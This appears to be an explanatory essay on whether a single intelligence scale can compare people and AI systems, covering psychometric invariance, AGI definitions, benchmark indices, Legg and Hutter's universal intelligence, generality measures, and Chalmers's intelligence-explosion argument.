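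Sühr and colleagues report that language models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary in the same pattern as people's, but the models' average scores can still look human. These questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores near the middle of the scale, where most people's averages also lie. A similar average is therefore very weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in models and people.

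### What an IQ score means for a machine

An IQ score shows how a person ranks among people of the same age. The test publisher gives the test to a large sample, works out what share of each age group falls below each result, and converts that share to a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people their age.

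A researcher can look up a language model's result in the same table, and the comparison accurately shows that the model answered more of these questions correctly than 98 per cent of people would. But psychologists also use IQ to predict performance on other tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to those predictions. If a verbal test has a loading of 0.8 on *g* and a spatial test has a loading of 0.7, the two correlate at 0.56, so people who score 130 on the verbal test should average about 117 on the spatial test. The human correlation gives no reason to expect a language model that scores 130 on the verbal test to score 117, or any other particular number, on the spatial test.

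Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI systems to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. They say it is an error to treat scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits without first checking invariance, and they recommend building new tests for AI. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that comparing a model's answers with people's can reveal something about its capabilities.

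Their objection also applies to comparisons between models. The benchmark MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a simple average across questions gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry. A developer could raise the average by training a model on legal questions, but it would be odd to say this had increased the model's general intelligence.

### Lists of abilities in place of a factor

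Some researchers start with a list of abilities instead of using factors. The ADeLe Team objects that the Epoch index depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so every score shifts as new ones are added. Their system rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, on scales that start at 0, with 5 as the highest level described. A model's score on an ability is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and that score stays the same when other models are added.

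*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* used these scales to add a human reference. It rated the demands of 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds and estimated how a pupil in about the top fifth would score. Language models reached that level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of abilities that could be compared.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defines a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The level is the negative logarithm of that share. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the method uses a language model to adjust the results of groups that have been tested. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*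 calls this extrapolation too fragile for now.

With this approach, the levels of different abilities all measure how rare success is among people. But a question that few people can answer may be easy for a machine, and one that most people can answer may be hard for it. A problem that no person can solve also has no level on the scale, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The most prominent list of abilities is in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, and weights each at 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 just under 60,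 with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

The profile is more informative than the total because it shows particular weaknesses that a high average could hide. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia.

The total is harder to justify, because its equal weights are a choice that nothing in the human data supports. If knowledge counted for 20 per cent and memory storage for nothing, GPT-5 would gain almost 10 points without any change in what it can do.

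A deeper problem with the choice of areas is that a factor appears only where people differ. The human model may therefore omit abilities that nearly all adults share but a machine could lack, such as remembering this morning's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by making memory storage its own area, but using the human model does not ensure that they have covered everything else. Hou and colleagues also found no clear sign that models' scores group into the same factors as people's scores.

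The ADeLe team, which promotes a competing system, objects that the definition lacks general scales of difficulty and so can't predict well how a model will do on new tasks. Predicting performance on new tasks is a fair test of any such list. The definition works better as a checklist of what an educated adult can do than as a measure of one quantity that adults and machines share.

### Equal units and useful predictions

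Even if people and models belonged on the same scale, the distances between scores might mean little. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that nothing in the data supports this. The equal steps come from the formula, which counts a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as one from 50 to 73 per cent.

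Someone could replace three models' capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 with 10, 100 and 1,000, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the second gap would now be ten times the first. The scores determine the order of the models, but the distances between them depend on the assumed shape of the curves. IQ has the same limitation, because the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by psychologists' definition.

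Scales with natural units don't solve the problem, because those units are not obviously units of ability. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. Measured in minutes, the step between the two was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings.

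This affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared at about that time, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the estimated acceleration may therefore come from the change in tests. The method used to detect the acceleration also wrongly found one in 38 per cent of simulations with steady progress.

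Lewis accepts that test scores mostly put models in the right order. A model that scores higher on a reasonable test is probably better at what the test is meant to measure, even if nobody can say how much better.

The best argument for the index is that it predicts results not used to calculate it. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, it explained 85 per cent of the variance. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the typical one explained 62 per cent. A rough index can evidently help people choose between models or follow their progress.

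These predictions all concern language models. To justify placing people on the index, a researcher would have to show that a person and a model with the same score do about equally well on tasks that neither has seen. Lewis expects the dimension that best summarises people to be only weakly related to the one that best summarises models. The Lab's data suggest the same, since a single number fitted the scores of both people and models only after the Lab had left out the tests on which they differed most.

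## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: a single scale that needs no correlations

A researcher can build a scale for all kinds of mind without correlations between test scores, by defining intelligence first and then working out what score any possible mind would get. Legg and Hutter (2007) took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* because they wanted an absolute measure for machines. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and the population of machines keeps changing.

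Legg and Hutter concluded from a collection of psychologists' definitions that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. They describe *g* as one theory of human intelligence, but their measure does not use it.

### Reward in every computable environment

The agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. Chess games, mazes and exams can all take this form. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

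The measure covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of agent π.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can't exceed 1.
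- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. No program can calculate K exactly either, so researchers could only estimate scores from a sample of environments. Legg and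 Hutter don't know how well people would do, but they suggest people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### The choice of weights

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. When simple environments count for more, agents that reason this way do better on average.

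*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The principle is advice about what to believe when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. It doesn't follow that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve typed characters, and an environment like a school or a forest would need a much longer one.

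The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of two species with opposite strengths. Suppose there are only two environments:

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 | Score with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.675 |

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the weights depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. Switching machines can lengthen the shortest programs by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a translation program can make the new machine imitate the old one. That limit is reassuring when the programs are very long, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Swapping the weights in the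 table changes their ratio by a factor of nine, a difference of only about three bits, while a program that translates between two ordinary programming languages is usually thousands of bits long.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large and called the measure "entirely subjective". In one example, an environment gives no reward ever again if an agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and full reward if it starts with any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for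 any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring programs to be only slightly longer than on some standard machine wouldn't exclude the trap, which lengthens the other programs by only about 7 bits. Researchers would also still have to choose the standard machine.

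The choice of weights would matter less if agents' scores were correlated across environments. Suppose many agents have scores in environments 1 and 2, with the same spread in each. If the scores are uncorrelated, the agents' totals under the two weightings correlate at 0.6. If the scores correlate at 0.5, as human test scores typically do, the totals correlate at 0.85, and if the scores correlate at 0.9, the totals correlate at 0.97. Universal intelligence does not require a general factor, but its rankings would be less arbitrary in a population that had one.

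### Ranking without weights

One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank one mind above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. An agent C with rewards of 0.95 and 0.85 would rank above both A and B. A and B would remain unranked relative to each other, because each does better in one environment. For any fixed list of tasks, this method ranks two minds exactly when every choice of positive weights would put them in the same order.

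The longer the list of tasks, the fewer pairs of minds it can rank. If two minds are equally likely to win on each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that either wins on all ten is 1 in 512. Correlations between tasks raise that chance. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people does better on all of *n* tests is 2/(*n* + 1). With ten tests that is 18 per cent, so even a strong positive manifold leaves most pairs of people unranked.

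The method works best when the gap between two minds is large. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good's definition, which requires neither *g* nor a set of weights, would place such a machine above every human, even though most humans could not be ranked against one another.

This ranking does need a limited list of tasks, in this case human intellectual activities. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent ever ranks above another. If two agents ever behave differently, then for each of them some environment leads both to the point where their choices diverge, then gives that agent full reward forever and the other nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks count. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, but adding tasks can at worst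 leave the two minds unranked.

### Generality and level of ability

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that gives each individual two numbers in place of one. They start with the difficulty of each task and plot how often the individual succeeds at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the individual succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level and fails at nearly all tasks above it. They calculate it in two steps:

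spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the successes − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Three individuals with the same capability can differ greatly in generality. In this example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with tasks spread evenly over the range:

| Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
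| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| None up to 5, all above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If two individuals both have perfect generality, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so ranking them requires no weights.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. They measured the difficulty of each series with a computable variant of program length. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and failed easy ones that followed other patterns.

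In another test, 496 people solved mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, yet some people were very general in the new sense. The correlation between generality and capability was only 0.03. An individual's generality is therefore different from *g*, which depends on how scores vary across a population.

This measure requires choosing a difficulty scale instead of weights. The questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for language models, so a model could appear to lack generality only because the scale is based on what people find difficult. The capability and generality scores also don't determine how to rank a very capable specialist against a less capable generalist.

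### Kelly on the variety of minds

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale by intelligence. He finds no scientific evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but in other ways its mind is much weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

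The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. A machine that did better than people at everything on an agreed list would be smarter than people in a clear sense, however many dimensions the list covered. Kelly predicts that no single machine will do this, because every design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones. But a machine could lose to the best specialised system at every task and still beat people at all of them. The trade-off is also less strict than he suggests, since general language models have overtaken specialised systems on many language tasks.

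Kelly could be right even if *g* is real, because people might differ from one another mostly along one dimension while people and squirrels differ along many.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

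Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess in the first place.

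The two claims are largely compatible, because LeCun was describing what brains do well within their limits, while Hassabis was describing what they could learn without those limits. However, Hassabis's kind of generality can't rank minds, because with unlimited time and memory a slow universal computer can calculate everything that a fast one can. Kelly had similarly argued in his essay that different computing systems are not equivalent once time and memory are limited.

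Neither side's argument depends on *g*. Correlations between people's test scores are not evidence about how wide a range of things a brain can learn.

### Chalmers's argument without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines Good's argument that machines more intelligent than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". If people can build such a machine, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can build a still more intelligent one, and so on. This version of the argument assumes that some measure of intelligence applies to both people and machines. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept *g* as a measure of human intelligence, but he doubts that the correlations found among people must hold for other systems.

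He therefore restates the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming and some kind of reasoning. It then needs three assumptions:

- An increase in programming ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that can program.
- People can create systems that program better than they do.
- Large enough increases in programming ability bring increases in reasoning ability.

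If all three hold, both abilities will keep growing unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

This version depends on a correlation between the two abilities, but not on *g*. Chalmers points out that the correlation has to hold only within one type of system that can keep producing its own successors. The programming system doesn't have to reason well itself, as long as it can build another system that does.

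The assumption of proportionate growth is harder to defend. Chalmers considers diminishing returns, in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, for a total improvement of only about 21 per cent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that such growth assumptions have too little support and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

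Chalmers also concedes that if the original argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. The restated version has the same problem, because a proportionate increase in programming ability means little without a unit for measuring that ability.
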